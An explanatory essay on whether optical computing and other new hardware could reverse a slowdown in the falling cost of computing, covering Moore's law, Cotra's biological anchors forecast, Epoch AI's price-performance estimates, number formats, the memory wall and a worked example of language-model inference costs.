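# Could optical or other new computing technologies reverse a slowdown in the falling cost of computing?

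## What is being asked, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

The cost of computing is the price of carrying out a fixed amount of calculation. Engineers measure calculation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A modern AI chip performs more than a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of them per second. The price has fallen for as long as electronic computers have existed. In *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), AI Impacts estimated that it had fallen roughly tenfold every five years since the 1940s, though more slowly in the 2010s.

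The falling cost of computing matters for AI forecasts because training an AI system takes an enormous number of FLOP. If a FLOP keeps getting cheaper, the same budget trains a larger system each year. Since the 1960s, the decline has depended on the integrated circuit, a silicon chip that carries many tiny electronic switches called transistors. Silicon chips may be nearing the limit of how much they can improve. If so, another technology might continue the decline, or even cut the price in one sudden step. The usual candidates are chips specialised for AI, processors that calculate with light, optical links between chips, and new kinds of memory and switch.

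### What the price of a chip buys

A computer needs logic (the part that calculates), memory (the part that stores numbers) and interconnect (the wiring that carries numbers between them). Neural networks, the systems behind current AI, use all three, but their arithmetic is repetitive. Most of it is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding grids of numbers. Accelerators, which are chips specialised for a narrow class of calculations, work well for neural networks because of this repetition. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as an accelerator for video graphics and turned out to suit neural networks. Google designed its accelerator, the TPU, for neural networks from the start.

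Chips can calculate faster than memory can supply them with data, and this widening gap is called the memory wall. Chipmakers try to reduce it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic in the same package. HBM adds to the cost of computing, as do the cables and switches that join thousands of chips into one machine. A chip's advertised speed doesn't account for the memory limit or these added costs.

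There are therefore two different measures. Price-performance is a chip's peak operations per second per dollar of purchase price. Cost-effectiveness is the useful computation hardware delivers per dollar over its whole life, counting memory, networking and electricity. For example, if chip B has the same price and memory as chip A but twice the peak speed, its price-performance is double, but its cost-effectiveness may be less than double because it spends more of its time waiting for data.

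| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 20,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars |
| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Price-performance (peak FLOP per second per dollar) | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 10 × 10¹⁰ |
| Share of peak speed reached in real work | 50% | 25% |
| Electricity and networking over four years | 5,000 dollars | 8,000 dollars |
| Cost-effectiveness (useful FLOP per dollar over four years) | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

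Price-performance has doubled, but the buyer is slightly worse off. A new technology that promises cheap arithmetic should be judged by whether it leaves the buyer better off, but its promoters usually quote something closer to price-performance.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Much confusion about whether progress is slowing comes from people using "Moore's law" for at least three trends. Strictly, it is the observation by Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes how densely manufacturers can pack transistors, not how much computing costs.

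Cost per transistor is separate from transistor density, though Moore's 1965 article was about it. If a new manufacturing process doubles the number of transistors per square millimetre but makes each square millimetre 60% more expensive, density has kept pace with Moore's law, but the cost per transistor has fallen by only 20%.

Forecasters want to know the trend in price-performance, also called "price-performance Moore's Law" (AI Impacts, *Recent trend in the cost of computing*). Price-performance can improve more slowly than transistor counts grow, because extra transistors do not automatically add speed. It can also improve faster, as it has in AI when designers found better uses for the same silicon. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of essays on hardware and AI forecasting, gives the move from general-purpose processors to GPUs as the main example, and argues that for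 this reason Moore's law explains very little about computing for AI.

Chipmakers used to be able to put more and faster transistors on a chip without making it run hotter. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge needed to switch it, per volt), times the square of the voltage, times the number of switches per second. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor k, capacitance falls by k, the square of the voltage falls by k², and the transistor can switch k times faster. Its power therefore falls by k², and so does its area, so a chip of the same size can hold k² times as many transistors, each of them faster, and run no hotter. This is called Dennard scaling. It ended around 2005, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so designers could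 no longer keep lowering the voltage. Since then, more and faster transistors on a chip have meant more heat per square millimetre, and cooling can remove only so much. Graphs in *Transformative AI and Compute* show the speed of ordinary processors falling below its old trend at about then, and designers turned to running many slower units in parallel.

Energy efficiency has been a headline number ever since, usually given in TOPS/W (trillions of operations per second per watt). Comparisons can mislead, because an operation on 8-bit numbers takes far less energy than one on 32-bit numbers. Two chips with the same TOPS/W may be doing quite different work.

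### How hardware prices enter a forecast

The best-known forecast of AI from computing costs is now partly a historical document. Ajeya Cotra, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) She first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020, using analogies with the human brain. The central values ran from about 10²⁸ FLOP, if a child's development is the right comparison, to about 10⁴¹, if the whole of evolution is. Then she estimated how much a developer could buy:

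computation affordable in a year = spending in that year × FLOP per dollar in that year

Another factor, algorithmic progress, is the discovery of methods that get the same result from fewer FLOP. For hardware, Cotra assumed that the price of a FLOP would halve every 2.5 years from 2025, which means that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years (its "doubling time"). She also assumed that the gains would level off after about six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. At a constant pace that would take 20 doublings, or 50 years, but she modelled the trend as an S-shaped curve, so growth slows well before it stops.

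For 2025, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost one billion dollars and, after a revision in 2022, that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which makes 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For 2040 she expected spending of 100 billion dollars, a factor of 100 more. FLOP per dollar doubles six times in those fifteen years, a factor of 64, so the total comes to about 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP if the levelling-off has not yet slowed hardware progress. But Cotra capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Once a developer reaches that cap, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and nearly all further progress has to come from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

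The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides one test of how much the hardware assumption matters. In 2022, 169 forecasters made predictions for it, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar derived a price halving time of 4.1 years from the superforecasters' answers. In the calculation above, that cuts the computation available in 2040 to about a fifth. When Hadshar put the tournament's figures for hardware, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model together, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to around 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed most to the delay, followed by the price of hardware.

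The two hardware figures are not quite comparable. The tournament question was about price-performance, based on the retail price of a widely used processor. Cotra was trying to estimate something closer to cost-effectiveness, and her 2022 revision shows how much the two can differ. Her 2020 estimate was based on a GPU that Nvidia released in 2018, whose successor was two to three times better per dollar. It used public rental prices, although large companies paid two to three times less. It also assumed that real programs reached a third of peak speed, but developers had since reached about half. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of between 6 and 14. The discount and the better utilisation involve no change to the chip.

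### What Cotra expected from new kinds of hardware

The 2.5-year halving time was not a pure extrapolation. Cotra itemised where about 20 years of gains might come from, and *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the factors:

- about 3 from more efficient transistors
- about 6 from designing chips specifically for deep learning
- about 2 from spreading research costs over longer product lives
- about 2 from lower sale prices once designs stop changing so fast
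- about 2 from economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation

They multiply to 144, or just over seven doublings in 20 years. That implies a halving time of about 2.8 years, close to Cotra's assumption. But only the first item is close to Moore's law in its strict sense. Cotra described the sixfold gain from specialisation as a one-time improvement. A factor of about 3 comes from spending less on communication, which by her figures made up 70–80% of the cost of a GPU, and a factor of about 2 comes from calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Most of the other items are also savings that a manufacturer can make only once.

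The foreseeable gains therefore total a factor of about a hundred, while the model's ceiling is a million. To account for the rest, Cotra pointed, in passages that Hadshar quotes, to silicon improvements that nobody had yet thought of and to a move to some "exotic" form of hardware. She noted that companies were already working on optical computing, and wrote that she would bet that "effective FLOP per dollar will eventually move past the plateau", perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Three-dimensional circuits (which stack layers of transistors), reversible computing (which saves energy by not erasing information) and quantum computing seemed to her somewhat more distant.

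"Optical computing" covers two different ideas. An optical processor performs part of a calculation with light. Because computers store numbers digitally, it needs data conversion circuits, some to turn digital numbers into analogue signals (DACs) and others to turn the results back (ADCs). An optical interconnect carries data between chips or machines as light, while ordinary electronics do the calculating.

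*Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, lists new paradigms such as optical computing among the possibilities she ignored. Her arithmetic does use one smooth curve for the price of a FLOP, with no date or probability for a jump, but her reasoning takes new paradigms into account. On her own numbers, a factor of several thousand out of the million has no itemised source in silicon, and she offered successors to silicon as one of two possible sources. She called the hardware forecasts the ones most likely to be "knowably mistaken", and said that she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed any hardware experts. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, she gave a well-researched case for faster progress through optical computing as an example of an objection whose numbers a forecaster should simply adopt.

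*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) found that Cotra's forecast was close on both spending and FLOP per dollar but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which tripled the value of a FLOP each year where she had expected a gain of about 30%. Computation adjusted for better algorithms grew 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold, and a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Hardware prices played a modest part in this growth. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it contributes 0.4 of the roughly 3.4 doublings a year. Some later forecasters do not start from prices. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked from bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips, and in that kind of forecast a new technology counts only when factories can produce it in quantity.

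### Jumps, levels and slopes

A discontinuity is a sudden jump in a trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and a new device improves it tenfold overnight, the discontinuity is a little over eight years. In a level effect, the trend shifts upwards once and then continues at its old pace, so the world stays about eight years ahead of schedule. In a growth effect, the slope changes permanently, for example if doublings begin to arrive every 18 months. Because a slowdown is a change of slope, only a growth effect reverses it, though a large enough level effect could hide it for years.

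The dispute is over which of these to expect from a successor to silicon, if one comes. Optimists point out that the price of computing kept falling as mechanical calculators gave way to electrical relays, then vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. On this view, each technology improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, but the next has always taken over in time to keep prices falling. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends a well-known graph by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and finds the trend essentially unbroken from 1900 to 2023, so it rejects doubling times of two to three years as a guide to the future. Cotra made a milder version of the same argument when she declined to project the slow decade from 2008 to 2018 over a period several times as long.

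Others expect the curve to flatten. The arguments Hadshar collects from the tournament's teams include that prices have fallen more slowly since about 2010, that each advance is harder than the last, and that chips may reach fundamental physical limits. Cotra's own list gives this view some support, because its largest item, specialisation, is a one-time gain.

One of the same teams suggested that optical, quantum, reversible or three-dimensional hardware could bring back doublings every one to two years, which would be a growth effect. Another saw optical neural networks as the strongest reason to expect a sudden drop in price, and the lack of any new technology "to pick up the flattening S-curve" as part of the strongest case on the other side. These opinions are weak evidence. The first team adds no independent support because it took its list of technologies from Cotra's report, and a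 third team complained that five of its eight forecasters had worked from faulty price data. The long record is better evidence, but it contains only four changes of technology. In each, the new switch replaced the old one throughout the machine's logic, whereas an optical processor would take over the matrix multiplication and leave the memory, the other logic and most of the wiring unchanged.

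## Is the cost of computing really falling more slowly?

The cost of computing is falling more slowly than it did in the 1980s and 1990s. For the chips that AI developers buy, however, there is little sign of a further slowdown since about 2010. The amount of computation a dollar bought grew unusually fast between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, but several of the recent gains cannot be repeated.

### The long record

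Many graphs of computing costs use data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, on machines from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. They measured millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per inflation-adjusted dollar, and counted only machines that outdid all earlier ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended the data to 2014 with prices from hardware websites, and still found exponential growth. AI Impacts calculated that computing per dollar in the extended series grew tenfold roughly every four years between 2000 and 2014, or 77% a year, which is faster than the average since 1940.

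A normal rate is hard to identify in this record. Before 1940, growth in the same series was closer to tenfold every twenty years. The economist William Nordhaus, who drew on much of the same early data, found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year after 1980. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested Koh and Magee's data and rejected a constant growth rate, because doubling times had become shorter over the long run. They questioned whether such trends could last, since one of the curves that fitted well reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible. Using the 1980s and 1990s as the baseline therefore means comparing the present with one of the fastest stretches on record.

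The measured rate of improvement also depends on the unit. In a data set that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2008, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, while FLOP per dollar took 7.7 years. MIPS counts instructions, which can be any step a processor takes. The FLOP figure is the better measure for AI because neural networks need floating-point operations.

### The slowdown of the 2010s

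The best-known evidence of a slowdown is AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017). GPUs were then the cheapest source of computation, so AI Impacts used two sets of GPU data. One combined peak speeds at 32-bit precision, mostly from Wikipedia, with launch prices. The other came from old copies of a web page where the benchmarking company Passmark ranked GPUs by test score per dollar. Peak speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, and test score per dollar every 12 years. In *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, Grace (2017) wrote that computing was taking about twelve years to become ten times cheaper, up from four, but stressed that this was tentative.

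Her caution was reasonable, because neither GPU series slowed down between 2011 and 2017. The slowdown appears only when they are compared with older series, which used other units and mostly other kinds of processor. GPUs in 2017 were also often far cheaper than the older trends predicted, which is odd if progress had been slower than those trends. Grace suggested that the conversion between units might be wrong, or that a burst of faster growth had gone unnoticed in between.

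Epoch AI later pooled 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, which is tenfold every 8.2 years. Most of the gap between this and AI Impacts' much slower result comes from the choice of chips. AI Impacts followed the cheapest computation available. When Epoch AI did something similar and kept only the GPU with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years, or tenfold every 9.8 years, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range. Tenfold every 8.2 years is only slightly slower than the long-run rate of tenfold every 7.7 years that Sandberg and Bostrom found for FLOP, so on that comparison the 2010s were only a little below average.

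The calculation is also sensitive to small samples. An AI Impacts estimate from 2019 put the doubling time at 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers but at 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit operation. Epoch AI doubted the 1.8-year figure because it seemed to depend on only nine data points. Epoch AI's own data, which had 16-bit figures for 91 GPUs, gave 2.3 years.

### What buyers have got since 2023

In August 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of how much computing power buyers of AI chips got per dollar. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total peak computing power of the AI chips that companies bought by what they paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

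Computing performance is measured here in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers, which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second in both cases. Doubling a chip's speed only by halving the length of the numbers therefore doesn't count as an improvement.

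Growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, while the H100 took most of the spending, the average improved by only about 6% a year. Then Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over, and the average roughly doubled each year. From the first quarter to the last, two and three-quarter years, it rose by a factor of 2.5, or 40% a year. The fitted line gives 49% because most of the rise came in the middle of the period. Epoch AI's figures for each chip imply a rise of only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The 90% interval describes how the twelve quarters scatter around the line, and it gives little guide to the next generation because the data include only one full changeover, from the H100 to Blackwell.

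The adjustment for precision is also incomplete. Two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and the later GB300, belong to generations with the same 16-bit speed in Epoch AI's hardware data, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. But the GB300 scores about a third higher in bit-operations per dollar, probably because Nvidia sped up arithmetic on very short numbers by more than their shorter length would account for. The GB300 accounted for over half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Counting it at its 16-bit speed instead, the average roughly doubles over the whole period, or grows about 30% a year from end to end. Whether that is fairer depends on how much of the buyers' work can run on such short numbers.

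The figure also covers only price-performance. Epoch AI uses the speeds on specification sheets, and real programs reach varying fractions of them. The chip prices exclude servers, networking and buildings, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at the price those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is lower than an outside customer would pay, so average price-performance improves when spending shifts towards those chips.

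*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. In its data, computing performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year, so performance per dollar grew by about 26% a year, doubling every three years. This estimate is rough because it is the difference between two rounded rates, but it suggests that complete systems improved more slowly than the chips inside them.

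Peak speed can also understate progress. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips evidently did more of this work than their peak speeds would suggest. The estimate covers only one use of the hardware and only one year.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts, per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time |
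|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, as Rieber and Muehlhauser extended it | 2000–2014 | MIPS | 77% | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | about 2011–2017 | Passmark score, cheapest GPUs | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak speed, 470 GPUs | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Pilz and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Performance of AI supercomputers | about 26% | about 3 years |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Peak bit-operations, chips bought | 49% | 1.7 years |

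### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the disagreement over AI chips comes down to number formats. The clearest way to see this is to compare two chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's flagship cost 5,700 dollars in 2016 (the P100) and 34,000 dollars in 2022 (the H100), and the newer chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The price rose sixfold. What the buyer got for it depends on which operations one counts:

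| Operations counted | P100, per second | H100, per second | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 9.3 × 10¹² | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 16-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 52-fold | 9-fold |
| 16-bit on the P100, 8-bit on the H100 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 104-fold | 17-fold |

Over about six and a half years, these gains per dollar are roughly 3%, 40% and 55% a year. All three are correct, but only the last matches the seventeenfold figure, and a factor of about two in that figure comes from halving the length of the numbers. Measured in bit-operations, the gain is ninefold, the same as in the 16-bit row.

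Data series that measure only 32-bit performance therefore understate progress in AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses this format and includes a warning that real performance may be higher, because developers now train mostly on numbers with fewer bits. Chip designers have largely stopped caring about 32-bit speed. Blackwell's B200 is slightly slower than the H100 at 32 bits but more than twice as fast at 16. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), 32-bit price-performance still doubled every 2.1 years, but the sample included gaming graphics cards, which do need 32-bit speed, and the best value in the sample was a gaming card from AMD.

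Epoch AI's own figures for AI chips differ for other reasons. In 2024 it reported that leading chips were becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, and it later raised the figure to 37%. The 49% on its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, now covers only the years since 2023 and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Differences in how Epoch AI calculated costs probably explain part of the gap too. When it compared leading GPUs over time, it included each GPU's share of the cost of an eight-GPU server and adjusted for inflation with a price index for the data industry. The newer estimate leaves out the server and adjusts for inflation with consumer prices.

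### Where the gains came from

A chip can become better value because its transistors are smaller or cheaper, designers use them better, the package holds more of them, or the seller cuts the price. The same Nvidia chips help to separate these causes.

The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon, and the H100 has 80 billion on 814. Density rose nearly fourfold, doubling every three years or a little longer, rather than every two years as in Moore's law.

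Cost per transistor is harder to measure. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all leading AI chips, does not publish what it charges for a wafer, the disc of silicon from which it cuts them, but what buyers paid Nvidia is public enough to compare. They paid about 37 cents per million transistors for the P100 and 43 cents for the H100, which is roughly flat after general inflation. These prices include memory and Nvidia's margin, so manufacturing costs may not have stayed flat. But buyers got no cheaper transistors over those years, so the whole gain in price-performance came from using transistors better.

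Designers did get far more work out of each transistor. The H100 has about five times as many transistors as the P100 but runs 16-bit arithmetic 52 times as fast, or about ten times as fast per transistor. Much of this gain came from tensor cores, circuits that do nothing but matrix multiplication. Shorter numbers added more. Epoch AI estimated in a 2023 report that chips with special support for 16-bit numbers ran, on average, about 8 times as fast in that format as at 32 bits, and that 8-bit support made them 13 times as fast. It equated such speedups with three to nine years of ordinary progress. Shortening numbers further would add little, because the usual formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further".

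Blackwell, by contrast, is faster mainly because Nvidia joined two large pieces of silicon in one package, with 208 billion transistors in all. TSMC makes it with a variant of the process it used for the H100, so smaller transistors contributed almost nothing. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 and 2.5 times its 16-bit speed, so speed per transistor did not improve.

On Epoch AI's figures, the GB200 gives about 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the H100's 2025 price. This implies that the GB200 costs about 1.4 times as much, though it has 2.6 times the transistors. Nvidia charges well above the cost of production, so it can double the silicon without doubling the price. Some of the best recent growth in price-performance may therefore reflect Nvidia's pricing more than any fall in the cost of making transistors. Epoch AI also assumes that the H100's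 price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which, with inflation, improved its price-performance by about a quarter without any change to the chip. Nvidia's margins can shrink further, but only until the price reaches the cost of production.

The cost of memory, by contrast, has been falling more slowly. Rieber and Muehlhauser found in 2014 that the amount of main memory (DRAM) a dollar bought was growing more slowly than before. The same was true of SRAM, the fast memory built into the logic chip, where the slowdown began around 1990. SRAM has since become hard to shrink as well. The standard memory cell in TSMC's 3-nanometre generation is at most about 5% smaller than in its 5-nanometre generation. A designer who moves to the newer process pays more for each square millimetre and saves almost no memory area.

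HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. It was also perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, when an executive at the memory maker Micron called the gap between demand and supply the worst in his 25 years in the industry. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips drove up memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles during 2025. Epoch's price-performance series ends that December and uses a single price for most chips throughout, so the 49% doesn't include the further rise in memory prices in 2026. If more expensive memory raises the price of the next generation of chips, price-performance could improve more slowly even if the logic keeps improving at the same rate.

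### Which Moore's law has slowed?

Growth in transistor density, the measure closest to manufacturing, has slowed. Density doubled about every three years between Nvidia's P100 and H100, and it barely rose with Blackwell. But the number of transistors in Nvidia's leading package grew from 15.3 billion in 2016 to 208 billion in 2024, doubling about every 2.1 years, which is close to Moore's rate. The count kept pace because the packages got larger. Package size has limits too, since a larger package uses more silicon, memory and power.

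The fall in the cost of a transistor has probably slowed most, although the public evidence is indirect. Growth in price-performance has not slowed in the same way. Measured in instructions, computation per dollar grew by nearly 80% a year from the 1980s until about 2014, a pace AI chips have not sustained for long. But estimates for AI chips since about 2010 mostly fall between 25% and 50% a year, with no downward trend. Cotra's assumption of a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% a year, is within that range. Epoch AI also puts growth since the early 2010s at a doubling every 2.5 years, and it sees Blackwell as continuing that trend.

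The case for a coming slowdown therefore has to rest on the sources of past gains, since the price record alone is not enough. Transistor density is improving slowly, little is left to gain from shorter number formats, and tensor cores are already standard. Nvidia could still cut its margin and packages could still grow, but both savings are limited. A forecaster who extends the 49% rate is assuming that designers will keep finding new sources of gains to replace these.

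## Is moving data, rather than calculating, the real bottleneck?

Optical processors and most specialised chips are meant to make arithmetic cheaper. Many hardware engineers think arithmetic is the wrong target, because a chip can calculate only as fast as numbers arrive from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) concludes that memory is the decisive constraint on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. This is largely right for generating text and for the cost of a chip's parts. The claim is weaker for training, and the electricity used to move data is a small part of the bill.

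### Why memory and logic are separate

An AI chip's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that logic made with a DRAM process is slower and uses more power than logic from a process designed for it, and that memory sharing its silicon with logic holds less data. Memory makers can also sell a plain memory chip to many customers, which keeps its price down.

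Logic chips carry some fast memory, called SRAM, but it takes up much more silicon per bit than DRAM. The chipmakers Cerebras and Groq tried to do without DRAM by filling their chips with SRAM. Language models soon became too large to fit, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

So most numbers have to be moved to the logic. To fetch one from HBM, the logic sends a command to a memory stack. The memory copies a whole row of cells into a buffer, then sends the requested part across the memory chip, down vertical wires through the stack, and over a thin layer of silicon to the logic. By Ma and Patterson's figures, this takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds, enough time for Nvidia's H100 to perform 10 million to 100 million operations.

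Programs can avoid most of that delay by requesting data in advance, but they are still limited by bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second. HBM raises bandwidth by using far more wires than ordinary DRAM, but its stacks have to sit along the edges of the logic. Because a chip's edge grows more slowly than its area, a chip twice as wide and twice as tall has room for four times the logic but only twice the memory connections.

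Between 2012 and 2022, the peak 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. That is 2.4-fold and 1.8-fold every two years. At a chip conference in August 2026, an engineer from the memory maker Micron put growth at about threefold every two years for computing speed and less than twofold for HBM bandwidth. He added that the memory wall was "maybe getting worse", as Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026) reported.

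### What a trip costs in energy

Sending a bit means charging a wire. The energy is ½CV², where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, which grows with its length. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic, but the wires to memory stay about as long as before.

The best-known energy figures come from *Computing's Energy Problem* (Horowitz, 2014), a lecture by a Stanford engineer about 45-nanometre chips. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) lists them alongside figures for Google's 7-nanometre TPU. Energies are in picojoules (pJ), trillionths of a joule.

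| Operation | 45 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 pJ | 1.3 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from ordinary DRAM | 1,300–2,600 pJ | 1,300 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from HBM | not available | 250–450 pJ |

In Horowitz's figures, one read from ordinary DRAM used as much energy as 350 to 700 multiplications. At 7 nanometres, a read uses the equivalent of 1,000 multiplications, or between 190 and 340 with HBM. AI mostly uses shorter numbers, which widens the gap. On the 7-nanometre figures reproduced in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026), a 16-bit multiplication and addition together take 0.32 pJ, while fetching one 16-bit number from HBM takes about 90 pJ, about 270 times as much.

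Newer HBM doesn't seem to have improved on this. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured three Nvidia H200s, which combine the H100's logic with larger and faster memory. The memory drew up to 248 of the chip's 700 watts while delivering 4.52 trillion bytes per second. That is 6.9 pJ per bit, or about 440 pJ for 64 bits, near the top of the range in the table. They modelled the next generation, HBM4, and found almost the same energy per bit when both run at full speed.

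The balance between the energy spent moving data and the energy spent calculating depends on how often a chip reuses each number it fetches, which varies a great deal from job to job. The ratio of 270 describes a chip that fetches a number, uses it once and discards it. In matrix multiplication, a chip can use each fetched number hundreds of times. At the H200's peak speed, the arithmetic would take about 160 watts on the 7-nanometre figures, compared with 248 watts for the memory. Lee and Bruck (Lee works for the memory maker SK Hynix) argue that physics may cap the growth of AI unless computation moves closer to the data, but these ratios alone are not enough to show that.

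### A worked example

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modelling AI hardware, divides the first figure by the second and gets about 295 operations per byte. Memory limits the speed of a job that needs fewer operations than that for each byte it reads, and arithmetic limits the speed of a job that needs more.

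Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At 16 bits each, they fill 140 gigabytes (GB). One H100 holds 80 GB, so suppose the model runs on a server with eight of them. Together they have 640 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 26.8 trillion bytes per second and a peak speed of 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token the server has to read every parameter, and it performs about two FLOP with each, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ in all. It also has to read the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which saves computing them again. In this model the cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook,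 gives the resulting limit:

shortest time per token = (size of parameters + number of users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

For one user, moving 141 GB at 26.8 trillion bytes per second takes 5.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take 0.018 milliseconds at peak speed, so the server runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

Operators avoid this waste by batching, which means generating text for many users at once. The server then reads the parameters once and uses them for all of them.

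| | 1 user | 256 users |
|---|---|---|
| Data read from memory per step | 141 GB | 484 GB |
| Time that memory needs | 5.3 ms | 18.0 ms |
| Time that arithmetic needs at peak speed | 0.018 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 190 | 55 |
| Tokens per second in total | 190 | 14,200 |
| Share of peak speed used | 0.3% | 25% |

Batching makes each token about 75 times cheaper, but the server still uses only a quarter of its peak speed. Adding users would hardly help, because the server has to read another cache for each one. At about 370 conversations the memory is full, and the server still uses only 28% of its peak speed.

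Real servers fall short of these limits, partly because the eight chips have to combine their partial results, usually twice in each of the model's 80 layers. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts the fixed delay for each exchange at about 30 microseconds on a server of this kind, even if only one byte moves. The 160 exchanges therefore take about 4.8 milliseconds per token, nearly as long as reading memory takes for a single user. Links that carry more data per second, optical or otherwise, would not shorten this delay.

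The links between chips matter when moving large amounts of data, and their capacity is also growing more slowly than chip speed. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) estimates that peak GPU speed grew about 48% a year between 2020 and 2025, while network capacity grew 25–32% a year.

### Reading and training are different

Before a model answers, it can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the same server reads the parameters once, in 5.2 milliseconds, and uses each one 4,096 times. The arithmetic takes at least 72 milliseconds, so faster memory would save almost no time here. In training, the chip also applies the same parameters to a large batch of text, and arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

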